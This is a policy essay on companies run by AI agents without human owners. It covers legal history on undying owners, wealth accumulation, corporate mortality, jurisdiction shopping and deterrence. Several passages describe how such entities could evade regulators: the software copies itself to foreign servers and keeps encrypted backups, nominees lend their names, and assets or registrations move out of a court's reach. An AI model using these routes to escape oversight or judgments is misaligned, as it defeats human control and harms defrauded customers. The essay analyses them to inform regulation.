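Most landlords and suppliers want ordinary money, so a company needs a bank account. In April 2026 Meow, a San Francisco start-up, announced that an AI agent could open a business checking account, issue cards, send payments and manage invoices through its platform (Crawford 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, written on Meow's behalf). According to the Miami Herald, the agent can also form the company and obtain its tax number, all from one typed instruction. Customers decide how much an agent may spend without human approval (The Next Web, *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*). Stripe, Mastercard, PayPal and Google are also building payment systems for agents. Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, telephone and banking.

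These products let an agent operate an account without a human, but opening the account still involves one. The US tax authority issues a company's tax number to a "responsible party", who must ordinarily be human. American banks must generally identify at least one human who controls a company before they open its first account. An agent can fill in both forms, but it needs a human's name to put on them. This is a real obstacle for an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense, but a small one for a founder willing to lend a name, or for software that can pay a nominee to do so.

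Humans still sign other documents. Andon Labs' two founders signed the lease for Andon Market, as they told Good Morning America in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. An LLC controlled by software could in principle sign its own lease. Landlords would decide on commercial grounds whether to accept a tenant with no human guarantor, and a large deposit might persuade them.

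Agents have less trouble reaching agreements with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff, and no human intervened once trading began. But the staff supplied the goods and kept what the agents bought.

### From a losing café to an independent company

Agents can already do most of the office work of a small business, and in simulations they finish with more money than they started with. No real shop run by an agent has covered all its costs, including computing, without human help. The claim that one soon will is an extrapolation, and there are sensible arguments on both sides.

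Running a shop may be the wrong test of whether an agent can earn its own income, because shops have thin margins and need people for physical work. An agent's best product is likely to be work it can do entirely on a computer. Steinberger's agents, for example, review code, scan it for security flaws and merge fixes. Companies pay people well for such work, and an agent selling it online would not need physical premises.

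Any firm can rent the same model, so competition should also push the price of the agent's work down towards the cost of the tokens. The agent would then earn just enough to keep operating. An ownerless company needs no more than that, but a human-run rival with better contacts or a trusted name could still take its customers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, treats how such agents will reshape markets and firms as largely an open question for economists.

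An ownerless company would have a clear advantage only where it is profitable to have no human to punish, which is why LoPucki expected such entities to prosper first in crime. None of the business experiments tested this prediction. A fraud doesn't need regular customers or a good reputation, so the losses at Andon Market are weak evidence about whether software could support itself dishonestly. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic raised a related worry that people could use money-making agents to finance harmful activities.

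Average results may also be a poor guide. If founders released a thousand such companies and 990 went bankrupt, the remaining ten could use their earnings to set up copies of themselves.

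## Entities that do not die: wealth and purposes that outlast people

Company law would never require any of those ten companies to stop. Their human competitors will die, and death is useful to a legal system in several ways. It usually splits a fortune among heirs, and it gives the state an occasion to tax, because property changes hands and someone has to value it. It also ends one person's control, so that people with other ideas decide what the money is for.

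Lawmakers have dealt with undying owners since the thirteenth century, and several of their remedies would apply to software-run companies with little change.

### The dead hand

In feudal England, a lord profited when a tenant died. An adult heir paid to take over the land, and if the heir was a child, the lord held the land until the child grew up. If there was no heir, the land went back to the lord under a right called *escheat*. A lord got none of this from a monastery, because it never died and was never a child. It also could not commit treason, for which a person forfeited land. Lawyers called such ownership *mortmain*, from the French for "dead hand".

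In 1279 Edward I banned new transfers of land into mortmain. According to *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2023), the ban covered every permanent grant of land or rents to religious houses, bishops and parish priests. Edward complained, in the translation in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, that lords were losing their escheats and that the realm was losing services meant for its defence. The penalty was forfeiture, and the people who had lost money enforced it. The immediate lord had a year to seize the land. If he did not, the next lord up had six months, and if every lord failed, the king took it. The Crown soon began to license exceptions.

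Churchmen also found ways around the ban. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Mortmain* (1797) described their "great address and subtle contrivance". The most successful method was the *use*, in which a donor gave land to laymen who held it for the benefit of a religious house, so that on paper no undying owner had acquired anything. Nominee directors could do much the same for software today. Church landholding remained a problem for the Crown until Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries in the 1530s and took their land.

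### Limits measured in human lives

The use developed into the trust, in which a trustee holds property for other people, the beneficiaries. Trusts let an owner leave instructions that bound the property long after his death, which created another kind of dead hand. English judges limited this power with the *rule against perpetuities*, which dates from 1682. The rule makes a future interest in property valid only if it is certain either to vest or to fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner created the interest. An interest vests when it is settled who is entitled to the property. An owner could therefore provide for everyone he knew and for the next generation until it grew up.

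Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, say the rule against perpetuities serves both to keep property on the market and to limit control by the dead. Lawyers found ways to make trusts last longer under the rule. An English trust could last until 21 years after the death of the last of Queen Victoria's descendants who were alive when it was created, or about a century in practice.

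The rule against perpetuities would barely restrict an algorithmic entity. It applies to future interests that depend on some condition, and a company that buys a building owns it immediately and unconditionally.

A separate question was how long a trust could save its income instead of paying it out. Peter Thellusson, a rich merchant, died in 1797 and left most of his estate to accumulate until the last of nine male descendants had died, when the whole sum would go to his oldest surviving male descendant. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005) recounts a well-known estimate that £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million. The family challenged the will and finally lost in the House of Lords in 1805. By then Parliament had passed the Accumulations Act 1800, which stopped others from copying Thellusson. It allowed accumulation only during the owner's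 life, for 21 years after the owner's death, or during the childhood of certain people. Parliament abolished the limit for most trusts in 2009.

The great fortune never appeared. When Thellusson's trust ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million.

Benjamin Franklin planned for even longer. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at interest to young men. His projection, quoted in the City of Boston Archives' *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, implies a 5 percent return, which turns £1,000 into about £131,000 in a century. Boston would then spend £100,000 on public works, and the remaining £31,000 would grow to £4,061,000 over a second century. By 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, according to Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site. BenefitsPRO (2017), a trade publication, calculates that Boston missed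 Franklin's target by nearly 33 percent and Philadelphia by almost 70 percent.

Sitkoff blames the poor record of such schemes partly on trust law, which long steered trustees towards bonds and mortgages, and partly on fees and commissions. BenefitsPRO blames local politicians. Software that bought shares in the whole stock market and paid no trustee could avoid most of these losses, so the examples of Thellusson and Franklin are only moderately reassuring.

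Companies once had time limits too. New York's incorporation act of 1811 limited manufacturing companies to 20 years and $100,000 of capital. The First Bank of the United States closed the same year because Congress declined to renew its 20-year charter. The Dutch East India Company's first charter, of 1602, ran for 21 years, but the Dutch authorities kept renewing it and the company lasted almost two centuries. American states later dropped most of these limits, partly to compete for company registrations.

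### Perpetual trusts

American states have since dismantled the rule against perpetuities too, because of a tax reform. From 1986 each person could put a fixed sum, originally $1 million, into a trust that would stay free of federal taxes on gifts, estates and transfers to grandchildren. Congress set no time limit on this exemption and relied on state law to end the trusts. A state that abolished the rule could therefore offer families a permanent exemption.

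Twenty states had abolished the rule against perpetuities by the end of 2004. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach compared the trust assets that banks and trust companies reported to federal regulators before and after each change. Abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 percent. Across the seventeen states that abolished the rule during the study period, this implies that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. That figure is the middle of a range, and Sitkoff adds that the data could not show how much of the money went into perpetual trusts.

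Only states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts gained any business, so abolition brought those states little direct revenue. The fees went to local bankers and trust lawyers, who had lobbied for the change. According to The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free*, 28 states allow perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. Nonprofit Quarterly lists South Dakota, Alaska, Nevada and Delaware as the most permissive.

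This history supports the argument that AI adds little. Rich families can already keep money together indefinitely, and legislatures gave up a limit more than three centuries old with little debate about its merits. But a perpetual trust still has beneficiaries, who want to spend the money.

### The trillion-dollar calculation

Yampolskiy makes a modern version of the Thellusson projection. If an artificial entity invested $1 million for 150 years at the average return of the past century, it would have $1.6 trillion, before adjusting for inflation. The implied return is 10 percent a year.

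The arithmetic is correct but gives the wrong impression, because prices would also rise and everyone else would also grow richer. A fortune's influence depends more on its size relative to the economy. If the fortune returns r a year and the economy grows at g, then after t years its share of the economy has multiplied by

((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

If the entity earns 5 percent a year and the economy grows 3 percent a year, both after inflation, the entity's share of the economy grows about 18-fold in 150 years. The original $1 million would then be as large a share of the economy as $18 million is today. The entity would be rich, but far short of Yampolskiy's "dollar trillionaires".

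The table applies the same formula to other cases. The two family cases assume that the family also spends nothing, but that every thirty years a member dies and the family pays estate tax at 47 percent, the top federal rate in 2005.

| Over 150 years | Final share of the economy, relative to the starting share |
|---|---|
| 10% return, economy growing at 6% (neither adjusted for inflation) | 260 times |
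| 5% return, 3% growth | 18 times |
| The same, less one percentage point a year in fees or taxes | 4 times |
| A family with a 5% return and five taxed deaths | Three quarters |
| One heir in that family, if each generation divides the money between two children | About one fortieth |

In the two family rows, tax at death cancels the whole advantage of compounding, and division among heirs then reduces each holding to almost nothing. Real families often avoid much of the tax, which preserves more of their wealth, but they also spend money, which reduces it.

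Most owners spend part of what they earn, so an entity that spends nothing gains on them even if its return is only average. It would stop gaining if returns fell to the economy's rate of growth. Sitkoff doubts that accumulation can concentrate wealth at all, arguing that a trust would have to outperform every other investment to do it, but that condition looks too strict.

### Companies rarely last

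The formula assumes that the entity survives, and most companies don't. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within ten years of entering the data. A company's risk of disappearing in the next year was roughly the same whatever its age or industry.

If half of all algorithmic entities failed every ten years, the chance of one lasting 150 years would be one half to the fifteenth power, or about 1 in 33,000. If founders released a million of them with $1 million each, a trillion dollars in all, about thirty would survive. Even after growing 18-fold, those survivors together would carry only as much weight as about $550 million does today.

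This probably overstates the losses, because Daepp and colleagues counted a company as dead when it stopped reporting sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of these deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation only 8 percent. After a merger, the assets usually continue under another name. If only half of the deaths destroyed a company's wealth, the wealth of about 1 in 180 companies would last 150 years. If only the bankruptcies and liquidations did, the share would be more than two in five.

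The data cover sixty years, so any figure for 150 years is an extrapolation. Daepp and colleagues point out that if the death rate they found held everywhere, no company would be 200 years old, yet several are much older. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, reputedly the oldest, began in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. But listed companies are unusually large, and Daepp and colleagues found that companies that start bigger tend to live longer, so a small software business on rented computers would presumably fail sooner.

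Two features of algorithmic entities could improve their odds of survival. Mergers are the most common cause of company death, but they normally need owners who are willing to sell. An entity without shareholders has no owners, so it might avoid being merged unless its software arranged a sale. Entities could also copy themselves to replace those that fail. If half failed each decade and every survivor set up one copy, their number would hold steady. The copies would need money, however, and splitting a fortune among them would break it up roughly as dividing it among heirs does.

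### No heirs and no payouts

Companies that do last usually pay out much of their profit to shareholders, who spend it, give it away or leave it to their children, so a company's potential immortality does not produce a permanent fortune. An algorithmic entity may have no shareholders or heirs to receive its money. It also costs very little to run. Based on the previous section's budget for an online business, running costs would take roughly 1 percent of a $1 million fund each year.

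Charitable foundations have held ownerless wealth for centuries. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, and public officials can sue trustees who misuse the money. In a private trust, the beneficiaries can sue. Sitkoff notes that even a trustee with "absolute" discretion to withhold income has to answer to a court, so beneficiaries can press for payment. Nobody has a claim on the savings of an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense, so nobody has a reason to ask a judge to release them. This makes such an entity different from an ordinary company or a family trust, but much less different from a badly supervised foundation.

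Rich people might fund AI-run entities through their wills. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, asks what would happen if a thousand AI companions inherited money from the people they had lived with. They might buy an island together, or hold enough to move markets. Software cannot inherit in its own name, but a will can leave money to a company that software runs. Judges have sometimes reduced gifts to non-humans. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, tried to leave $12 million to her dog, but a judge cut this to $2 million. A judge would probably find it harder to cut a gift to an LLC, because companies are ordinary recipients of bequests.

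An entity that only accumulates wealth does limited harm, because it has to invest the money and other people's businesses get to use it. The danger grows when the entity starts to spend, whether to buy up a market or to gain political influence, so much of the risk depends on its purpose.

### Fixed purposes and changing models

Yampolskiy uses the term "selfish meme" for a purpose built into a company. A programmer could write a religion, an economic doctrine or a joke into the software that runs a company, and the company would then pursue it with all its money. A human organisation can also start with a fixed purpose, but each generation of managers reinterprets it, and a court can redirect a charity whose purpose has become impossible.

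Lawyers give two reasons for limiting control of property by the dead, and AI weakens one and strengthens the other. The first is that owners have limited foresight. The legal historian Brian Simpson, whom Sitkoff and Schanzenbach quote, wrote that owners should not tie up land for longer than they can reasonably foresee. Capable software weakens this argument because it can adapt its methods to conditions the founder did not foresee. The second reason is fairness between generations, since living people have a claim to decide how their society uses its property. Software strengthens this argument because heirs and judges can bend the terms of a will, but a program that controls the money can keep blocking their changes.

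This assumes that the program stays the same, but so far AI models have been replaced much sooner than human managers. Cheong reports that OpenAI retired its model 4o in 2026, while it faced eight lawsuits over the model's effect on vulnerable users, although many people had grown attached to it. A company that rents its model from a developer would have to change models many times in 150 years. Each new model might interpret the founder's instructions a little differently, as heirs do. The developer's training choices would also influence the company's actions, giving humans some indirect control over it.

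A change of model need not disturb the company, though. Cheong explains that an AI system's memory is mostly text stored outside the model, which other software feeds back to it. A new model can read the old one's files and take over the bank account the same day. Anthropic changed the model behind its office shop without changing the shopkeeper's name or job. In law, replacing the model is not a death or a transfer of property, and no tax is due.

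The founder's other option is to run one downloadable model forever. This would preserve the purpose exactly, but the company's competitors would be using newer and better models. A fund that only held shares might survive this way for a long time, while a trading business probably could not. The rapid replacement of models therefore makes it doubtful that an active company would keep to its founder's purpose for a century, but it does almost nothing to break up the company's fortune.

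### Limits on duration, saving and size

The simplest remedy is an expiry date. A legislature could give any company without human owners a fixed term, as New York did for manufacturing companies in 1811, or borrow from trust law, where the law professor Paul Haskell proposed a 125-year limit in 1988. That would be far too long here, since an entity could do all its harm in the first ten years. But if the term were short, the company could form a successor shortly before expiring and transfer everything to it, and the same software would continue to run it. An expiry date works only if the assets have to go to someone the software does not control.

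A compulsory payout achieves the same result more directly. With a 5 percent return and 3 percent economic growth, an entity required to give away about 2 percent of its assets each year would keep a constant share of the economy. If it had to give away 5 percent, as American foundations do, its share would fall below one hundredth of its starting level in 150 years. Again, the money must go to outsiders, and the law would have to name them, because there are no shareholders to receive a dividend.

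A tax avoids the need to find recipients. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6 percent of their value every ten years, which replaces some of the tax that deaths would have produced. The family in the table paid 47 percent every thirty years, or about 2 percent a year. An annual charge of that size on ownerless companies would have roughly the same effect as taxing estates, though it wouldn't divide the wealth among heirs.

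A state could abolish any of these limits to attract business, as states have done with the rule against perpetuities. Some American critics of perpetual trusts want a federal rule for this reason. A national law would stop competition between states, though not between countries.

The last option is a cap on wealth. Yampolskiy gives such laws "no chance of passing" and expects clever AI systems to get around them anyway. The first claim is a guess about politics, but the second is persuasive. An entity close to the cap could split in two for the price of a registration, and the authorities would have to prove that the same software controlled both halves. A percentage charge on wealth avoids this problem because it takes as much from a hundred companies with $1 million each as from one company with $100 million, as long as the law doesn't exempt small companies.

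## Entities with no fixed place: moving out of a regulator's reach

A state can tax or cap only the wealth it can reach. Courts will usually hear a case if the defendant lives or does business in their territory, or if the harmful conduct took place there. Enforcing the judgment is harder, because a court's officials have no power abroad. The winner has to ask a foreign court for help there, and foreign courts commonly refuse to collect another country's fines and taxes.

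LoPucki argues that an algorithmic entity is much harder to reach than a person because it can move in three ways, separately or together. Its software can move to other computers, its assets and operations can move to other countries, and the company can change its place of registration. People can also flee a judgment, but most don't because they would have to leave their homes, families and careers, and a fugitive can still be in only one country at a time.

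### Moving the software

To move, the software copies its files to a computer abroad, starts the copy and gives it the passwords to the company's accounts. If it runs on a downloadable model of one terabyte, the transfer takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At 9 cents a gigabyte, a common price for taking data out of a cloud service, it costs about $90. Running the copy costs far more, because a model of that size needs a server with several expensive chips. A company that rents its model from a developer has to move only its own instructions and records, but the developer can end its access.

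The original can keep running after the copy starts. LoPucki expects intelligent software to keep backups in several countries and to use encryption to avoid detection. Governments might still be able to find and destroy software that breaks the rules. LoPucki treats this as a technical question outside the scope of his article and assumes that governments would fail. Much of his pessimism depends on that assumption.

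### Moving the assets and operations

Money moves almost as easily. A bank transfer takes between a few seconds and a few days, and a bitcoin payment usually settles within about an hour. Inventory and equipment take weeks to ship, and land can't be moved, so a company can only sell it.

LoPucki concedes that a government keeps power over whatever an entity leaves in its territory. It can pass laws that apply abroad and enforce them against local property, as the United States does when its bankruptcy courts claim a debtor's assets worldwide. It can also make compliance a condition of doing business there. American states may exclude foreign companies as long as doing so does not interfere with interstate commerce, but in practice they require little more than a name, a local agent to receive court papers and a fee.

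### Moving the company

A company can change its nationality without moving any property at all. LoPucki describes four methods.

| Method | Steps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets | Form a company in the new country, transfer everything to it, dissolve the old company | Possible taxes, and some assets are hard to transfer |
| Merger | Form a company in the new country and merge the old one into it | Both countries must allow it |
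| Conversion | File for the same company to continue under the new country's law | Both countries must allow it |
| Domestication | Register a non-US company in Delaware or Nevada while it keeps its foreign registration | Only those two states offer this version |

A company that owned only money and code could sell its assets in a day to a new company formed through Delaware's one-hour service. The sale might leave no public record. A company could also prepare to move by domesticating in Delaware in advance. If its original jurisdiction became hostile, it could then give up its registration there and continue under Delaware law.

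LoPucki checked these methods in the eight foreign jurisdictions where he had studied software control. Six offered at least one way in and one way out. China and Japan offered none, although an entity could put assets into a company there and later sell them and withdraw the proceeds. Some of these routes have since narrowed. British companies, for instance, lost access to the EU's merger scheme when Britain left the single market at the end of 2020.

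### The internal affairs doctrine

Changing registration matters because of the *internal affairs doctrine*, under which the law of the place where a company is registered governs its internal organisation, wherever it does business. The doctrine is sensible because a company that operates in fifty states cannot follow fifty sets of rules for electing its directors.

According to LoPucki, the internal affairs doctrine, despite its name, affects far more than the managers and shareholders who chose to take part in a company. The place of registration also determines who may form a company, what they must disclose and how far humans must take part in running it. In many European countries, it even determines when a creditor can pierce the corporate veil.

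In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark had to let a company registered in Britain register a Danish branch, even though the company did all its business in Denmark. Its founders had registered it in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement.

California applies parts of its corporation law to companies that operate mainly there, and several European countries expect a company to register where its headquarters are. LoPucki thinks these rules would barely affect an algorithmic entity. California's rules, for example, cover shareholder meetings and board elections, which have no practical effect in a company where software makes every decision.

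That is a good criticism of the existing rules, but a country need not accept every foreign company. After Britain left the EU, a Munich appeal court held in 2021 that a British company run from Germany no longer had limited liability there. A country could also refuse to recognise companies that no human controls. American states have less freedom to do this. Delaware's highest court has held that the US Constitution requires the internal affairs doctrine, and the US Supreme Court has come close to agreeing.

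### Charter competition

Governments also have a financial reason to be permissive. Registration fees and related taxes supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004, and some small countries depend on such income too. The competition for this income is called *charter competition*, after the charter that creates a corporation. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano defended it as the "genius of American corporate law" because states that want fees have to respond to what investors need.

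LoPucki replies that customers, accident victims and the police, as well as investors, have an interest in who can run a company and whether anyone can identify them, but they don't choose where it registers. If companies want no regulation and can pick their regulator, he expects competition between regulators to end with no meaningful regulation.

He therefore concludes that one permissive jurisdiction can make everyone else's rules ineffective. If Delaware banned software control, founders would register in Nevada. If the whole United States banned it, they would register in the Cayman Islands, or perhaps in Argentina if its bill becomes law, and keep their American customers. Bayern once wrote that legislatures could "easily amend" their LLC statutes to prevent autonomous entities, but by 2019 he too thought that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would work.

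### Finding out who controls a company

A ban would also require governments to recognise algorithmic entities, and most company registries were not built for this. Delaware records who filed the papers, an agent who accepts court documents and an office address. Annual reports normally name a director as well, but none of these people has to know who owns the company. When LoPucki filed a report for BA 230, the corporation he had registered with no board, he named no director. Delaware accepted the report and still listed the company in good standing in August 2017.

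Investigators may also be unable to trace a company's owners through a registry that records shareholders. The shareholder may be a company in another country, owned by companies in two more countries, one of which keeps no ownership records. Investigators therefore look for the *beneficial owner*, the human who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever names appear on its papers.

International standards require firms that form companies for clients to check the clients' identity. LoPucki describes a test of this rule, led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman, in which researchers sent 7,462 requests to 3,773 such firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier experiment, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not contain his name, then opened an account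 for it at one of the five largest American banks using a scan of a driving licence with an old address.

An algorithmic entity in LoPucki's strict sense has no beneficial owner, because the international definition covers only humans. If required to name one on a form, the entity would have to reveal what it is or falsely name a human. LoPucki saw some value in forcing that choice, since investigators report that front men usually confess when the police confront them. A confession may lead the police to the person in charge of an ordinary shell company, but with an algorithmic entity it would lead to a series of emailed instructions. These might expose the entity but would not give the police anyone else to arrest.

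### Ownership rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

LoPucki doubted that Congress would ever require companies to disclose their beneficial owners. He cited a forecast that a 2016 bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. But in 2021 Congress passed, with support from both parties, the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

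The government has since undone most of the beneficial ownership reporting requirement. An interim rule in March 2025 exempted American companies, and a final rule in August 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A software-controlled LLC formed in the Cayman Islands may therefore have to report its foreign owners when the same LLC formed in Delaware would not.

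Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026. They say the rule exempts 99.9 percent of businesses and that FinCEN plans to finish deleting the data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). Delaware and Nevada, two of the leading sellers of company registrations, are among the states suing. The exemptions remain in force while the case proceeds, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Act also survives, because the Supreme Court refused to hear challenges from two small-business groups at the start of its 2026 term, as reported in MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*.

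Opponents of the Act object mainly to its cost. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN estimates of nearly $30 billion in the first two years for about 32.6 million businesses. That is roughly $920 each, a real burden on a small shop. LoPucki thought compliance would take little work, since the vast majority of companies have a single owner.

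Britain, by contrast, has since November 2025 required directors to verify their identities before their company can be formed. Anyone with significant control, such as a holder of more than 25 percent of the shares, must do the same within 14 days. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of live companies have complied. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

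These checks establish that a director is a real person, but not that the director makes the decisions, so a nominee with a genuine passport could pass. The checks would still make it harder to invent directors and easier to notice when one person holds thousands of directorships.

EU countries have had to keep registers of beneficial owners since a 2015 directive. Luxembourg opened its register to the public in 2019. In 2020, for the first time, the country removed more companies than it created, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). This suggests some owners valued secrecy more than their companies, although they may have formed new ones elsewhere.

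A court ruling later ended general public access. The replacement rules require outsiders to have a legitimate interest, which the law presumes for journalists and researchers who work on money laundering (Transparency International, *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*). In September 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 18 member states over these access rules (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *Two months on*). Police and other competent authorities do not depend on public access.

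From July 2027, a single EU regulation will treat anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company, or as little as 15 percent in high-risk sectors, as a beneficial owner. Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) describes a separate test for people who control a company by other means. No member of Bayern's 1,000-member LLC would meet the ownership test, since each might own a tenth of one percent. Nobody would meet the control test either, because only the software has control. EU rules then use the company's senior managers instead, so the entity could name a nominee.

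### What cannot move

LoPucki's conclusion is strongest for rules about forming companies. Rules about doing business are harder to escape, because even a company with no fixed home depends on people in particular places for things it needs.

Banks are the most developed checkpoint. The new EU regulation will also cover crypto-asset services, lawyers, notaries and firms that form companies, according to Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing*. An entity could hold cryptocurrency in its own wallet without using any of them, but it would probably encounter one when converting the cryptocurrency to ordinary money.

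Every copy of the AI that controls such an entity runs on chips in some building, and three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. A government could order them to close an account, and they could do so within minutes. But it would need to know which account to close, and whether a backup exists with a provider elsewhere. Export controls on advanced chips can slow the construction of large data centres, but they would hardly affect a small company that needs one server.

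Customers are the hardest thing for a relocating entity to replace. The European Union could require every company that sells there to have an accountable human, wherever it is registered, and could order payment firms and online marketplaces to refuse companies without one. A lawful business that ignored the rule would lose most of its income, but a fraudulent one would lose much less because it can reach its victims by email and collect in cryptocurrency. Conditions on market access would therefore work worst against the criminal entities that LoPucki expected to prosper first.

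### What coordination has achieved in tax and shipping

Multinational companies have long used low-tax countries in much the same way, booking profits in places where they do little business. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15 percent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 percent, then, leaving deductions aside, the parent company's country can collect the missing €10 million. If it does not, other countries where the group operates can.

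This design is useful because it does not need the tax haven's consent. The haven can keep its low rate, but the group saves no tax by moving there. A similar rule could impose a human-control requirement on algorithmic entities registered in places that have none.

The tax agreement also shows how slow and incomplete coordination can be. Negotiations on profit shifting began in 2013, and the first countries applied the minimum tax in 2024. In January 2026 the participants agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the tax's two main cross-border charges. The revenue threshold would exclude almost any algorithmic entity likely to exist soon.

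Shipping is a closer comparison. A shipowner can register a vessel under a *flag of convenience*, the flag of a country with which the owner has no real connection. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity. The country of registration is responsible for safety on board, but some countries have enforced the rules poorly.

Under *port-state control*, the country where a ship docks inspects it regardless of its flag. Fourteen European maritime authorities set up a joint system in 1982. They share inspection results, detain dangerous ships and can ban repeat offenders from their ports. Under the main safety treaties, inspectors must also give no better treatment to ships from countries that never signed them, so registering a ship in one of those countries does not help its owner avoid the rules. Some ships still escape these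 controls, including a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that carries sanctioned oil between willing ports and changes names and flags to avoid attention.

Both cases count against LoPucki's claim that regulation cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction adopts it. A group of large markets can achieve a great deal without the cooperation of permissive countries. But large companies and ships are easy to find, whereas a company run by software may look like any other small online business.

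### An order to dissolve

Suppose software runs company X, registered in country A, which has cheated its customers of $5 million. Copies of the software run company Y in country B and company Z in country C. X has $1 million in a bank in A, and it sent $2 million to Y the week before the trial ended. Z has earned $3 million from its own customers, some of whom live in A and still owe it $500,000. A court in A orders X to dissolve.

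| Target | What the court in A can do |
|---|---|
| X and its $1 million | Close the company and put a liquidator in charge of its money, contracts and records |
| The $2 million sent to Y | Declare the transfer invalid, but rely on a court in B to recover the money |
| The $500,000 owed to Z | Seize it, if there is a legal ground for making Z pay X's debts |
| Z's other $2.5 million | Nothing directly, unless a court in C agrees to help |
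| The copies in B and C | Nothing directly, although it may have power over a cloud provider with offices in A |

The customers can be fairly sure of recovering only $1 million. They can realistically hope to recover the money from Y, because most legal systems let a liquidator undo transfers that a company made to escape its creditors. About sixty countries have also adopted a United Nations model law that helps foreign liquidators in insolvency cases. The customers are much less likely to recover anything from Z, because it is a separate legal person and running the same software as X does not by itself make it responsible for X's debts.

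The court would have had even less power if X had converted into a company of country B before the judgment. American courts hold that only the courts of the state that registered a company can dissolve it. English courts can wind up a foreign company that has a close enough connection with England, but even if A's courts could do the same, B would decide whether to remove X from its register. A could still seize X's property in A and forbid X to trade there.

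A human fraudster could set up the same three companies, and the court would face the same problems with Y and Z. But if the fraudster lived in A, a judge could order them to bring the money back to A and jail them for refusing. Courts often reach property abroad this way, through a person who controls it and whom they can arrest. This method fails if the only human in A is a nominee without the passwords.

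## Punishing and identifying an entity with no body

A court can take money from an AI-run company even if there is nobody to jail. Whether the threat of losing money deters the company from breaking the law depends on what it would gain, how likely the authorities are to catch it and how much it has to lose. Economists have analysed human crime in these terms since Gary Becker's work in the 1960s.

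### When a penalty deters

Take an offender that cares only about money. An offence would bring a gain of G, the authorities would catch and punish the offender with probability p, and the penalty would cost S. The offence is a bad bet if

p × S > G

A fraud that earns $2 million and has a 50 percent chance of detection therefore needs a penalty of more than $4 million. A legislature can set the fine as high as it likes, but a court cannot collect more than the offender has. If the offender's assets are worth A, the condition becomes

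p × (the smaller of S and A) > G

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful, and they take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses their victims would otherwise bear.

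Suppose an algorithmic entity has $1 million, earns $2 million from fraud, and moves the proceeds out of the court's reach as they arrive. It can lose at most $1 million, so at a 50 percent chance of detection its expected loss is $0.5 million. Even if the court could also seize the $2 million, the expected loss would be only $1.5 million. A higher fine would not increase the expected loss, because the entity could not pay the existing one.

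Prison changes the result because it can deter people who have no money to lose. Suppose a human controls the company, keeps the proceeds and would give up $4 million to avoid a prison sentence. The expected loss is half of $5 million, or $2.5 million, so the fraud no longer pays. This assumes that every controller the police catch goes to prison, and the fraud pays again if fewer than three in four do.

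Splitting the assets among copies has the opposite effect. The table assumes that each group's ten companies share its money equally and that only one commits the fraud.

| Who commits the $2 million fraud | Most the offender can lose | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Entity with $1 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Company with $1 million whose human controller would go to prison | Equivalent of $5 million | $2.5 million |
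| One of ten entities that share $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Entity with $5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| One of ten entities that share $5 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |

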